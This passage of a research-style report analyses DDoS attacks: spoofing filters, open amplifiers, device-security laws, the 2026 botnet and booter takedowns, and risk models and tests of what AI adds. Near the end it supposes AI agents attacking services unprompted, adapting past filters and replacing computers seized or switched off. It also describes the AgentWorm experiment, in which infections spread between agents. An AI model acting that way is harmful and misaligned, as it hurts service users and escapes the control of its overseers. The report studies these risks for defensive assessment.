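Reflection requires packets that carry the victim's address as the sender. An internet provider can recognize most of these packets when they leave a customer's connection, because it knows which addresses it assigned to that customer. If a packet carries any other sender address, the provider's router can discard it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has recommended this check since 2000 in BCP 38. The check works best close to the sender, because a network on another continent receives packets from millions of addresses over one link and usually can't tell which are false.

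The main obstacle to filtering is that the provider pays for it while other networks get most of the benefit. The provider has to configure and maintain its routers, and it may accidentally block a customer who legitimately uses addresses from two providers. The filter stops the provider's customers from sending spoofed packets, but it doesn't stop spoofed packets arriving from elsewhere. Suppose filtering costs a provider €20,000 a year and prevents €200,000 of damage, of which 1 percent would have fallen on its own customers. The filter is well worth its cost to society, but the provider and its customers gain only €2,000.

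Many networks still don't block outgoing packets with spoofed source addresses. Matthew Luckie and colleagues reported in 2019 that at least a quarter of the networks tested over the previous year let such packets out. Volunteers ran the tests on their own connections, so the share among all networks could be higher or lower.

Even a few networks that don't filter spoofed traffic are useful to attackers, because amplification needs so little of it. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues paid booters to attack their own test network. The largest attack used time servers and peaked at about 20 Gbps. With an amplification factor of 600, that takes about 33 megabits per second of spoofed requests, which one rented server can send. A single hosting company that doesn't filter could therefore supply several booters.

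Other networks can put pressure on such a company, and this becomes easier as fewer such companies remain. *Assessing the Aftermath* lists industry action against spoofing since 2021, along with takedowns and warnings, among the measures that appear to have slowed the growth of the booter market for a while. Hiesgen and colleagues found that reflection attacks fell in all five of their data sets in 2021, which fits the timing of the industry action but is weak evidence that it caused the fall.

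If every network filtered out traffic with forged source addresses, reflection attacks would end, but botnet floods would not, because an infected television can attack from its true address. In *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study of police action against booters, Collier, Thomas and colleagues believe these services were already moving from reflection to botnets that send traffic directly.

### Closing open amplifiers

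The owner of a time server can turn off the debugging feature that produces long replies, and the owner of a DNS resolver can set it to answer only its own users. These fixes take little effort, but owners who skip them rarely suffer, because the attack traffic harms someone else.

Booters need only a tiny share of the available servers. Across 16 attacks, Kopp and colleagues counted 868 time servers in use, when a search engine for connected devices listed about 9 million potentially usable ones. If owners had fixed 99 percent of these, 90,000 would have remained, about a hundred times as many as the booters used. This comparison overstates the surplus, because many of the 9 million may have amplified little or nothing, and the researchers tested only a few booters. But the booters could clearly replace servers they lost. One changed about 30 percent of its set over two weeks, then switched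 to a new set from one day to the next.

The same booter sold an ordinary package for about $20 and a premium one for about $179. Both used the same time servers, but the premium attack delivered 5.3 million packets per second, compared with 2.2 million for the ordinary one. The extra money evidently paid for more spoofed requests rather than more time servers. Spoofing filters would therefore have hindered this booter more than closing a moderate share of time servers.

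Closing amplifiers works better for protocols with few usable servers. Kopp and colleagues found that Memcached attacks were weaker and less reliable than attacks using time servers, despite Memcached's very large amplification factor. They believe this is because open Memcached servers are concentrated in fewer networks, whose operators notice the abuse sooner and fix it.

Attackers can respond by changing protocols. Cloudflare describes such a switch in the third quarter of 2026, when floods using the directory protocol CLDAP fell by 99.5 percent and DNS amplification rose by 215 percent. If these percentages compare shares of all network-layer attacks, as they appear to, CLDAP fell from roughly 10 percent of attacks to 0.05 percent, while DNS amplification rose from about 1.1 to 3.43 percent. That increase made up for less than a quarter of the share that CLDAP lost. Cloudflare doesn't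 explain the collapse. Either owners closed their CLDAP servers or attackers stopped using them for other reasons.

### Security rules for devices

Laws on device security aim to make botnets harder to build. Since April 29, 2024, the United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network. Manufacturers may no longer ship every unit with the same default password, the weakness that Mirai exploited. They must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one.

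The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. It entered into force on December 10, 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Under the main requirements, which apply from December 11, 2027, manufacturers must design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

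Both laws will reduce the number of vulnerable devices slowly, because they mostly govern new products. If owners replace 10 percent of their remaining old devices each year, 59 percent will still be in use after five years. The European reporting duty covers older products too, but it won't get a camera fixed if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Regulators also have little power over a foreign seller who ships cheap devices directly to customers, and one country's rules do nothing about infected devices in another.

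A ban on shared passwords also leaves other routes of attack open. According to Help Net Security, the KimWolf and JackSkid botnets infected devices supposed to be shielded from direct contact with the internet. A strong router password would not help if the attacker reaches a television from inside the home network, through software the owner installed. The European law's requirement to fix flaws is more relevant to such cases, provided the device receives the update.

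An infected device usually keeps working, so its owner has little reason to fix it unprompted, and infections can last for years. *Assessing the Aftermath* cites research that found millions of computers still infected with Conficker years after defenders had taken over the botnet's command channel. Many routers in the VPNFilter botnet also remained compromised two years after authorities disrupted it.

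### The takedowns of 2026

Seizing a botnet's command servers can stop attacks from millions of devices at once without repairing any of them. In March 2026, the US Justice Department and foreign partners disrupted Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets whose operators sold access to other attackers. US investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, KimWolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000.

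Anyone who can infect the devices again can still use them, and the original operator may regain control if the malware can find instructions another way. Some botnet operators publish the location of their command servers on a public blockchain, a ledger with copies on thousands of computers, so police can't remove the information by seizing one server or domain.

A month later, police acted against booters. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that 21 countries took part in an action week on April 13 as part of Operation PowerOFF, a continuing campaign. They took down 53 domains, arrested four people, issued 25 search warrants and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to suspected customers. According to The Hacker News (2026), police obtained databases with over 3 million user accounts, so the warnings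 correspond to at most about 2.5 percent of accounts. The number of customers is unknown because one person can open several accounts.

In an earlier round of PowerOFF, the UK's National Crime Agency and partners in 15 countries seized 27 booters and arrested three administrators. The operation had to seize another 53 domains in 2026, which shows that the market had survived, although one booter often uses several domains.

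### Whether the 2026 takedowns reduced attacks

Cloudflare suggests that both operations may have worked. It describes the fall in very large attacks in the third quarter as "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets, and it offers PowerOFF as a possible reason why traffic declined after April. Both suggestions rest on before-and-after comparisons, which are weak evidence on their own because the declines might have happened without the takedowns.

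The obvious way to measure the botnets is to count attacks above 1 Tbps. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) gives the counts up to June, and Cloudflare's next report will add those for the third quarter.

| Quarter | Attacks above 1 Tbps | Average per day | Police action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 219 | 2.4 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 130 | 1.4 | Four botnets, March |
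| Second quarter of 2026 | 805 | 8.8 | PowerOFF, April |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 251 | 2.7 | |

The number of attacks above 1 Tbps rose sixfold in the second quarter, which suggests that the botnet takedown did not quickly remove much of the capacity for them. Attacks lasting more than three hours also increased, from 38,865 to 108,976. The third quarter looks like a success only when compared with the second, since it still had nearly twice as many attacks above 1 Tbps as the first.

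The figure for late 2025 may not be comparable with the others. That December's botnet campaign alone included 902 hyper-volumetric attacks, averaging 4 Tbps. If only 219 of them had exceeded 1 Tbps, those 219 would have had to average about 13 Tbps, which is unlikely. The three quarters of 2026 are therefore a safer basis for comparison.

The effect may have been delayed if rival operators took over the abandoned devices in the spring, used them heavily and then lost them as owners and internet providers cleaned them up. But that would mean attackers were most active in the three months after losing their servers. Cloudflare's published counts also don't identify the botnets behind the 805 attacks, so there is no direct evidence that rivals took over the devices.

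Attackers may also have replaced the lost botnets with other methods. Cloudflare reported that CLDAP reflection attacks grew by 580 percent between the first and second quarters, which is consistent with a move away from botnets. (SiliconANGLE gave the growth as 882 percent, perhaps because one figure compares numbers of attacks and the other compares shares.) However, CLDAP attacks had almost disappeared by the third quarter and DNS amplification remained below 4 percent of attacks, so these two methods could have made up for the lost botnets in the spring but not in the summer.

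The third-quarter data fit better with attackers switching to newer botnets and smaller attacks. Cloudflare names two new botnet variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, and attributes nearly half of the quarter's network-layer traffic to Mirai variants. It also counted 57 percent more network-layer attacks than the quarterly average for the first half of the year. The share of UDP floods, which attackers can send directly from infected devices or rented servers, more than doubled to 31.31 percent. None of this shows that the customers of the four botnets launched these attacks, and the attack count may have risen partly because Cloudflare gained customers.

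The simplest explanation is coincidence. Few attackers can exceed 1 Tbps, and one of them can launch hundreds of attacks in a single campaign, as happened in December 2025. A campaign that ran from April to June could account for most of the rise and the fall, regardless of what the police did. The takedown may still have helped, because the second quarter could have been even worse without it. Monthly attack counts for each botnet would help distinguish between these explanations.

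Cloudflare's case for PowerOFF is weaker because it uses a poor measure. Web requests and the volume of attack traffic both reached their peak for the first half of 2026 in April, then declined. A decline after a peak month is unsurprising, and a few very large attacks can affect total volume more than thousands of small ones from booters. The number of small attacks would be a better measure, and it was high in the third quarter.

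That rules out a large, lasting reduction in such attacks but not a brief one. Earlier takedowns reduced attacks for about six to ten weeks. A similar reduction starting on April 13 would have ended between late May and late June, and a dip of that length can easily go unnoticed in a quarterly total.

### Studies of earlier booter takedowns

Researchers have examined earlier takedowns with weekly data, which can reveal short effects. Collier and colleagues used the records of decoy reflectors from June 2016 to April 2019. They fitted a statistical model, a negative binomial regression, that estimates how many attacks to expect in each week from the long-term trend and the time of year. The model adds a coefficient, c, for the weeks after a police action:

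expected attacks after the action = expected attacks without it × e^c

After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, attacks were 32 percent below the expected number for ten weeks, with a margin of 27 to 37 percent. Attacks fell by 30 percent for 13 weeks after the booter section of HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed. After police took down Webstresser, a major booter, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 percent for three weeks, starting two weeks after the takedown. Meanwhile, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led that operation, rose by 146 percent, probably in retaliation.

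The method may overstate how well police actions explain the drops. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell clearly below the level the model predicted and compared these periods with a list of known events. The list included more than a dozen arrests, sentences and seizures, so some matches could occur by chance. Differences between countries make it less likely that chance explains all of them. The Webstresser takedown had clear effects in the United States and several European countries but no statistically significant effect in Russia, where booter users had less reason to fear extradition.

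Kopp and colleagues studied the same FBI action using traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and found less benefit. Traffic to reflectors fell immediately, but they found no significant change in the attack traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks.

Differences in data and methods can partly explain why the two results disagree. Kopp and colleagues had records for at most about four months around the takedown, so they could not compare that Christmas with earlier ones. Collier and colleagues suggest that this hid part of the effect, because a flat number of attacks can reflect a reduction if attacks normally rise over the holidays. The studies also counted different attacks. Kopp and colleagues based their method for recognizing attacks on time-server traffic, and their stricter definition required more than 1 Gbps. Collier and colleagues found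 that the fall was mainly in attacks using LDAP, a directory protocol that attackers abuse in its CLDAP form. A real fall in small LDAP attacks could therefore barely show up in Kopp and colleagues' results.

*Assessing the Aftermath* examines a larger operation, which seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters on December 14, 2022, and another 13 domains on May 5, 2023. It applies the same kind of model to four sources of data. The table shows its coefficients for the first wave, converted into percentages.

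| Source | Attacks per week, before and after | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy reflectors | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −62% to −3% |
| AmpPot decoy reflectors | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −63% to −13% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −26% to −4% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% | −8% to +6% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −20% to −5% |

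The reduction was probably real, because all four sources showed it at about the same time and it was clearest in UDP attacks, the type most associated with booters. But its size is uncertain, and the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any source.

Christmas makes the first result harder to interpret. The model estimates a 37 percent fall in the Hopscotch data and an 18 percent fall in Netscout's UDP attacks around Christmas 2021, when there was no such takedown. Each fall is either nearly as large as the one a year later or slightly larger. Because the other two sources showed no significant fall in 2021, the researchers still attribute part of the later reduction to the police. They describe their estimate as an upper bound. The data include only two Decembers, which gives the model little basis for estimating a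 normal one.

Booters recovered quickly because a seized domain is easy to replace. Of the 48 booters in the first wave of seizures, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically within two days, and the median time from registering a new domain to having a working website was two hours. An AI system that rebuilt websites faster would save these operators very little time.

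Visits to the booters' new domains stayed 80 to 90 percent below the old level, but the total number of attacks recovered. *Assessing the Aftermath* suggests that customers moved to new booters or other methods. The two largest booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, had also survived both waves.

Warnings aimed at customers may reduce attacks for longer than seizures do, and for less money. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling young people in Britain who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped increasing during those months, while attacks on American addresses, which had followed a similar pattern until then, kept rising. This comparison is better evidence than a fall in attacks after a seizure, because a worldwide change in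 the booter market should have affected both countries. Attacks on British addresses began increasing again soon after the advertisements ended, and later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

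## Risk models and expert estimates of what AI would add

AI can speed up one step of an attack without increasing the number of attacks. For example, it could help operators rebuild booter websites faster, but they already do this within hours. Researchers who estimate what AI would add to cyberattacks therefore often divide an attack into steps, look for the step that limits the number of attacks, and ask whether AI makes that step easier. Their estimates are structured judgments rather than observations, and most predate the AI models of 2026.

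### The rate-limiting step

The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* applies this reasoning to distributed denial-of-service attacks. If attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a week rather than 2,000, something must be restraining them. A step may get harder the more often attackers do it. For example, an extortionist who has already tried the most promising companies has to search longer for the next one. If the difficulty rises steeply, the step is rate-limiting. The attacks may also provoke a reaction that restrains them, such as a police crackdown after a wave of outages. The institute calls this a thermostatic effect.

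On this view, better AI significantly increases the number of attacks if it eases every rate-limiting step, no strong reaction holds the number down, and defenders gain less from the same AI. Easing one step is not enough if another limits attacks just as much. The table shows how the analysis treats each step.

| Step | Does it limit the number of attacks? | How AI could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
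| Setting up servers | No | |
| Infecting devices | Sometimes | Finding flaws and ways to exploit them |
| Commanding the botnet | No | |
| Finding victims | Only when attacking many small organizations | Collecting details about each organization |
| Tailoring the attack to the victim | Yes, for application-layer attacks | Analyzing the website and imitating its users |
| Collecting a ransom | Sometimes | Answering victims' questions about payment |

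Golden Gate Institute concludes that application-layer attacks are likely to increase. These attacks must be tailored to each website, which used to take too much skilled work to do on a large scale, but AI can do much of that work. The Institute expects only marginal growth in network-layer attacks, because AI would do little to ease the shortage of easily infected devices and profitable, unprotected targets.

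The forecast for network-layer attacks is the less well supported of the two. The analysis lists finding device flaws as something AI may help with, but treats the supply of easily infected devices as barely affected by AI. Both can be true only if AI mostly finds flaws in devices that attackers could already infect. And the shortage of profitable victims restrains only extortionists, because a hacktivist, or a gamer who pays a booter to disconnect a rival, doesn't need a victim who can pay.

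The analysis also expects prosecution to become an important restraint only if attacks get much worse. The police actions of 2026 suggest that attacks may have reached that point, but earlier booter takedowns reduced attacks for only weeks, so prosecution is probably a weak restraint.

Published traffic data can't show whether the forecasts were right. Cloudflare's count of network-layer attacks tripled within a year, which is far more than marginal growth, but new botnets and additional customers could explain the increase without AI. The number of malicious web requests stayed roughly level in 2026, but a tailored attack may need only a few requests per second, so thousands more of them would barely change the total.

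### What happens if attack capacity is fixed

A small invented example shows what faster planning can and can't do. Suppose a group's botnet can carry out 12 attacks a day and its members can research 12 possible victims a day. The number of attacks is whichever of these is smaller:

attacks per day = min(attacks the botnet can carry out, victims the group can research)

If an AI agent researches 1,200 potential victims a day instead, the group still carries out 12 attacks with the same total traffic, but it can choose its targets from a much longer list. Suppose an average outage costs the victim €10,000, while outages at the most vulnerable 1 percent cost €200,000 each. Daily damage could then rise from €120,000 to €2.4 million. In practice the increase would be smaller, since organizations with the most to lose are more likely to have bought protection. But a forecast that AI will not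 increase attack traffic does not rule out an increase in harm.

Capacity need not stay fixed if AI can find new flaws in devices. A botnet constantly loses devices as owners replace or restart them and internet providers block them, so its size settles at about

devices = new infections per day × average number of days before a device is lost

If a botnet infects 10,000 new devices a day and each stays infected for an average of 30 days, the botnet levels off at 300,000 devices. If each device sends 10 megabits per second, the total is 3 terabits per second. AI that doubled the infection rate would double the botnet's size and traffic, as long as enough vulnerable devices existed. If only 400,000 existed, the botnet could not grow beyond that number. If internet providers also used AI and removed infected devices after an average of 15 days, the botnet would shrink back to 300,000 devices,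 even with an unlimited supply of vulnerable ones.

The supply of vulnerable devices has proved less fixed than the forecast of marginal growth implies. For example, residential proxy networks gave the operators of Aisuru-Kimwolf a new route to a very large number of televisions in people's homes. How much AI would add to network-layer attacks depends heavily on whether it finds such routes sooner than people would, and faster than manufacturers and internet providers can close them.

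### Evidence from studies of computer worms

Attackers can also compromise devices on a mass scale with a worm, a malicious program that spreads between computers without their having to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

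The study leaves out worms that build botnets, such as Storm Worm, whose botnet attacked anti-spam websites and security companies. It accepts that denial of service could cause large economic losses, but argues that the losses depend heavily on the victim and that damaging the data on many infected computers could do more harm. The outages in Luxembourg and at La Poste support the point about victims, since the shorter one was more dangerous. But the study counts only economic damage and excludes effects on health, so its decision to leave out botnets is not evidence that an attack on emergency calls would matter less.

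The study is still useful because it examines what happened when a difficult step in building a worm suddenly became easy. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They conclude that developing such exploits is the main obstacle to worms of this kind, and most of the people they surveyed agreed.

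This is better evidence for the rate-limiting-step argument than a list of steps, because the obstacle actually disappeared for a while. But it is a single episode, and the study attributes recent major worm attacks to states, so the episode doesn't show what individuals would do with the same help. For individuals, Halstead and Righetti rely on evidence from 1998 to 2005, when software was less secure and lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems.

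Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability of being able to release a damaging worm in a given year by the probability that at least one member would be willing. If the result for class *i* is *p*ᵢ, the probability of at least one attack is

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)

For example, if one class had a 10 percent probability of attacking, another had 20 percent and the rest had none, the total probability of an attack would be 28 percent rather than 30, because both might attack in the same year. Multiplying this total by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm. The calculation for AI-assisted attacks assumes that AI does not help defenders.

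Halstead and Righetti then asked what would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months of full-time work. Such an exploit must work against more than 10 million systems, require no action by their users, and give the attacker extensive remote control. By default, respondents had to assume that anyone could download the AI model and use it without safeguards.

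Under the model, this capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents for direct estimates, in which the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These estimates come from few people. Thirteen successful forecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave of the survey in July and August 2025. Thirteen forecasters but only four experts answered the second wave in December and January, so one changed answer could noticeably move the experts' median. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and gave all respondents a 16-page version of their own account of the threat. They removed their estimates from it to avoid influencing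 the answers, but respondents who agreed that exploits were the main obstacle had still read an argument for that view.

The survey is indirect evidence about denial of service, and it could support either a higher or a lower estimate of what AI would add. A botnet can grow without advanced exploits, because shared passwords and old flaws are often enough. AI could therefore help botnet operators well before it could help someone build malware as damaging as NotPetya. But operators already infect millions of devices by simpler means, so each new exploit may add less to what they can do.

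An elite exploit could still produce a botnet larger than any known one. If an attacker used it to take over 10 million devices and each sent 10 megabits per second, the flood would reach 100 terabits per second, about three times the record. Many office computers share a connection, so the total could be much lower. The survey's dollar figures don't apply to such a flood, because sending attack traffic doesn't destroy a computer's files.

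The median expert and the median forecaster both thought the risk would be lower if the AI model stayed behind a company's safeguards, or if defenders got access to it four months before its public release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. A head start would help even less against botnets, because many cameras and televisions never receive updates, even if their manufacturer learns of a flaw early.

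### SaferAI's quantitative model

The research organization SaferAI has modeled denial of service directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine attack scenarios, one of which is a distributed denial-of-service attack. Each scenario uses the same basic calculation:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

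In the denial-of-service scenario, the attackers are a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months to work, up to $1 million to spend and existing attack infrastructure. They use a rented or purpose-built botnet to attack banks, retailers, telecommunications companies or internet companies for hours or days, and may demand a ransom. In the baseline, AI gives them no meaningful help. Murray and colleagues estimated baselines from past attack rates and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

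The attackers in this scenario already have infrastructure and money, so it is of little use for estimating what AI would do for a person with neither. It also excludes booter customers, political attacks on governments and attacks on hospitals, which include many of the cases that matter most for essential services.

In the model, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, including denial of service. The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware (malicious software that encrypts data for ransom) against large companies. In the denial-of-service scenario, the probability that an attack succeeds also rose. But Murray and colleagues report that AI appeared to reduce at least one other factor, which must be the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage.

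That reduction may be partly an artifact of how they represented uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they used a distribution whose mean is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the baseline for attempts ranges from 5 to 100 and the most likely value is 10. The mean is then about 24. If an estimator thinks AI would raise the most likely value to 12 but gives a narrower range of 8 to 20, the mean falls to about 13. The estimator expected more attacks, but the calculation produces fewer. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often narrowed skewed ranges in this way.

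A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated AI's effect in denial of service and seven other scenarios. The researchers gave it five descriptions of imaginary experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Human experts made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because each scenario required dozens of judgments.

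In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 percent on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the same bias affects the denial-of-service scenario, its estimate of AI's effect is too low. Even if the simulated experts agreed with the human ones, their estimates could still be wrong, because nobody has measured the actual increase.

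The simulated experts' reasons resemble Golden Gate Institute's argument. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of change in the nine scenarios, and the reasons they gave were the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. This is weak confirmation because a language model trained on people's writing about cybercrime may simply repeat a common view.

The measures of AI ability are also a poor match for floods. Murray and colleagues linked each factor to either Cybench, a set of security puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. At least eight of the 47 BountyBench tasks they ranked involve denial-of-service flaws, including the one they ranked easiest. Success on those tasks is relevant to attacks that crash or exhaust an application, but neither test measures whether an attacker can gain and keep control of a million televisions for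 a flood.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their numbers for decisions without further validation. Their models also leave out most reactions by defenders. A model that multiplies separately estimated factors can miss that the victim of a successful denial-of-service attack may buy protection the next day, and that a group that finds attacks more profitable may launch more of them.

### Google DeepMind's framework

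In its 2025 framework for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities, Google DeepMind assesses the cost of each stage of an attack to identify where AI could reduce it most. Golden Gate Institute reports that the framework draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across 20 countries. The institute considers the framework far more comprehensive than its own work, but notes that the framework does not forecast which categories of attack will increase. Denial of service is one of the framework's attack categories, according to Murray and colleagues, who used those categories as a starting point for their scenarios.

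Comparing costs also suggests that AI would change tailored attacks more than ordinary floods. The booter that Kopp and colleagues studied charged about $20 for its ordinary package, so an AI system that did all the planning for free could save a customer only part of that. To use invented figures for a tailored attack, suppose that adapting it to one website takes a day of expert work costing $500, and that an AI agent could do the same work for $5. An attacker with $5,000 could then prepare 1,000 attacks instead of 10, but would still need machines to carry them out.

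### Assumptions that newer AI models have overtaken

The survey and the SaferAI models describe AI that is now at least a year old. Murray and colleagues based their "state of the art" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and on an OpenAI agent that solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench's detection tasks. They noted that the BountyBench figure probably understated what the best models could do. They also estimated the risk from a hypothetical AI system that reliably solves every task in both tests, and found it significantly higher. That estimate is probably the better guide to the risk from the strongest models of 2026.

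The GovAI survey has also become dated. When respondents answered, leading models were good at finding software flaws but weak at turning them into working exploits. Halstead and Righetti write that models' ability to develop exploits improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert had expected AI to give hackers the elite-exploit capability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They did not think the threshold had been reached when they published, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available.

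The Golden Gate Institute's categories of AI also need updating. The institute classed agents that can reliably carry out long tasks in messy environments as more advanced than the models then available, and expected them to speed up the search for victims. Companies now sell agents for such work, so the forecast for application-layer attacks no longer depends on technology that has yet to be invented.

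Estimates that depend on the skill needed to find and exploit flaws need revising more urgently than those that depend on bandwidth, because a better language model does not increase a television's upload speed or make a network allow spoofed packets out.

### The case for greater concern

The argument from limited capacity is much weaker for tailored attacks, which need little traffic. A team of people can study only a few websites at a time, but a large number of agents could study a thousand and attack them all in the same hour. In the earlier hypothetical archive search, 480 devices could use up a server's capacity with each making at most one search per minute. Attacking 1,000 such servers at once would take 480,000 devices, less than half the lowest estimate for Aisuru-Kimwolf. If those servers belonged to one country's clinics, benefit offices and banks, people would also lose the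 alternatives they would normally turn to.

Defenders can partly counter this threat by switching off a website's search function during an attack. A company that protects many websites can also recognize an attack pattern on one and block it on the rest, which may be easier when agents run on the same AI model, because their traffic may be similar. These defenses help least at small public bodies that have no protection company and no staff on duty at night. The number of such bodies whose failure would quickly hurt people therefore matters more than the number of websites an agent could study.

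An AI agent could also adapt during an attack. If a filter blocked one kind of request, the agent could try another without waiting for a person to notice. This would give it an advantage over engineers who make each change by hand, but a smaller one over automatic defenses, which can respond within a second or two. A large model may take longer than that to decide on its next step. Ordinary programs can already switch between methods of attack, so an agent would add the most where the right change depends on understanding how a particular website works.

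To adapt, an AI agent also needs reliable information about whether its attack is working. It might stop too early if it mistook a block on foreign visitors for an outage, a risk Radware noted in checking hacktivists' claims. Checking from many places would give the agent better information, but would require more machines and leave more traces.

Autonomy may weaken the threat of arrest more than any other restraint on attacks. British advertisements about the law seem to have discouraged some young people from using booters, but warnings about prison don't deter a program. Police can still arrest a person who orders an AI system to attack, but a system that attacked without instructions would have no operator to deter.

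Even when police can't deter an attacker, they can seize servers and domains, and cloud companies can close accounts, whether a person or a program is using them. An AI system also needs computers to run on, which its developer or a cloud company may be able to switch off. A system that could replace whatever it lost would be more dangerous, because seizures would stop it only temporarily, as has happened with many booters.

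Military cyber agents are a more immediate version of this concern, because states already give their hackers legal cover. A state could direct many agents against an opponent's services with little fear that anyone would be arrested. But the most capable states also have the most skilled people, so AI may increase the number of operations they can run at once more than it expands what they can do. These states also have reasons for restraint. In Murray and colleagues' scenarios for attacks on power grids, the attackers try to cause serious disruption without provoking full-scale retaliation.

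That kind of restraint works only if attackers can control the weapon. Halstead and Righetti note that Russia designed NotPetya to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world. NotPetya could not rewrite its own code or choose new goals, and their estimates leave out worms that can do so after release. An agent that spread on its own and adapted to each network could therefore be more dangerous than the worms they modeled. It could also fail more often, since every decision would be another chance to attract attention or cut off its own access.

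None of these models estimates the risk that an AI system attacks a service without being told to. SaferAI's method compares attacks with AI to a baseline without it, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks down for a kind of attack that doesn't yet occur. Multiplying a baseline of zero by any number still gives zero. An estimate would have to start from how often AI systems take such actions on their own when they have the means. Measuring that requires tests and incident records rather than a count of criminal groups.

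## Controlled tests of AI systems on the skills an attack needs

Tests of AI systems can replace some of the guesses in risk models, but so far researchers have tested only component skills, such as finding software flaws and breaking into networks. No published test appears to have had an AI system carry out a denial-of-service attack from start to finish in a closed network. Such a test would need a simulated service with ordinary users, a limited number of machines for the attacker and a defender who filters traffic, and it would have to measure how long the service stayed unavailable.

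The closest experiment is *AgentWorm* (2026), which tested an attack that spreads from one AI agent to another. The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, on one physical computer. They combined three ways of infecting an agent with three goals, one of which was to exhaust resources, and used five language models. They scripted the first infection and measured only what the agents then did on their own. The agents were victims that passed the attack on, and they did not have to overload any service outside the test computer. The experiment is therefore evidence about how an attack might spread among agents, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could take a website offline.

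### Finding software flaws

Some software flaws let an attacker crash a machine, which can cause an outage directly, but only on machines that run the flawed software. Others let an attacker take over machines and add them to a botnet, which can then flood any service with traffic.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found flaws of both kinds. The clearest example for denial of service is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker remotely and repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections. Anthropic notes that firewalls and other critical infrastructure run on OpenBSD. But far fewer machines run OpenBSD than Linux or Windows, so the flaw threatened a limited set of services.

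The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen less serious findings. The criminal group in SaferAI's denial-of-service scenario, with up to $1 million to spend, could pay for 50 such searches if it had access to the model.

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash from each attempt from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program).

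| Worst result of an attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 (simpler crashes) | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful more |
| Tier 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |

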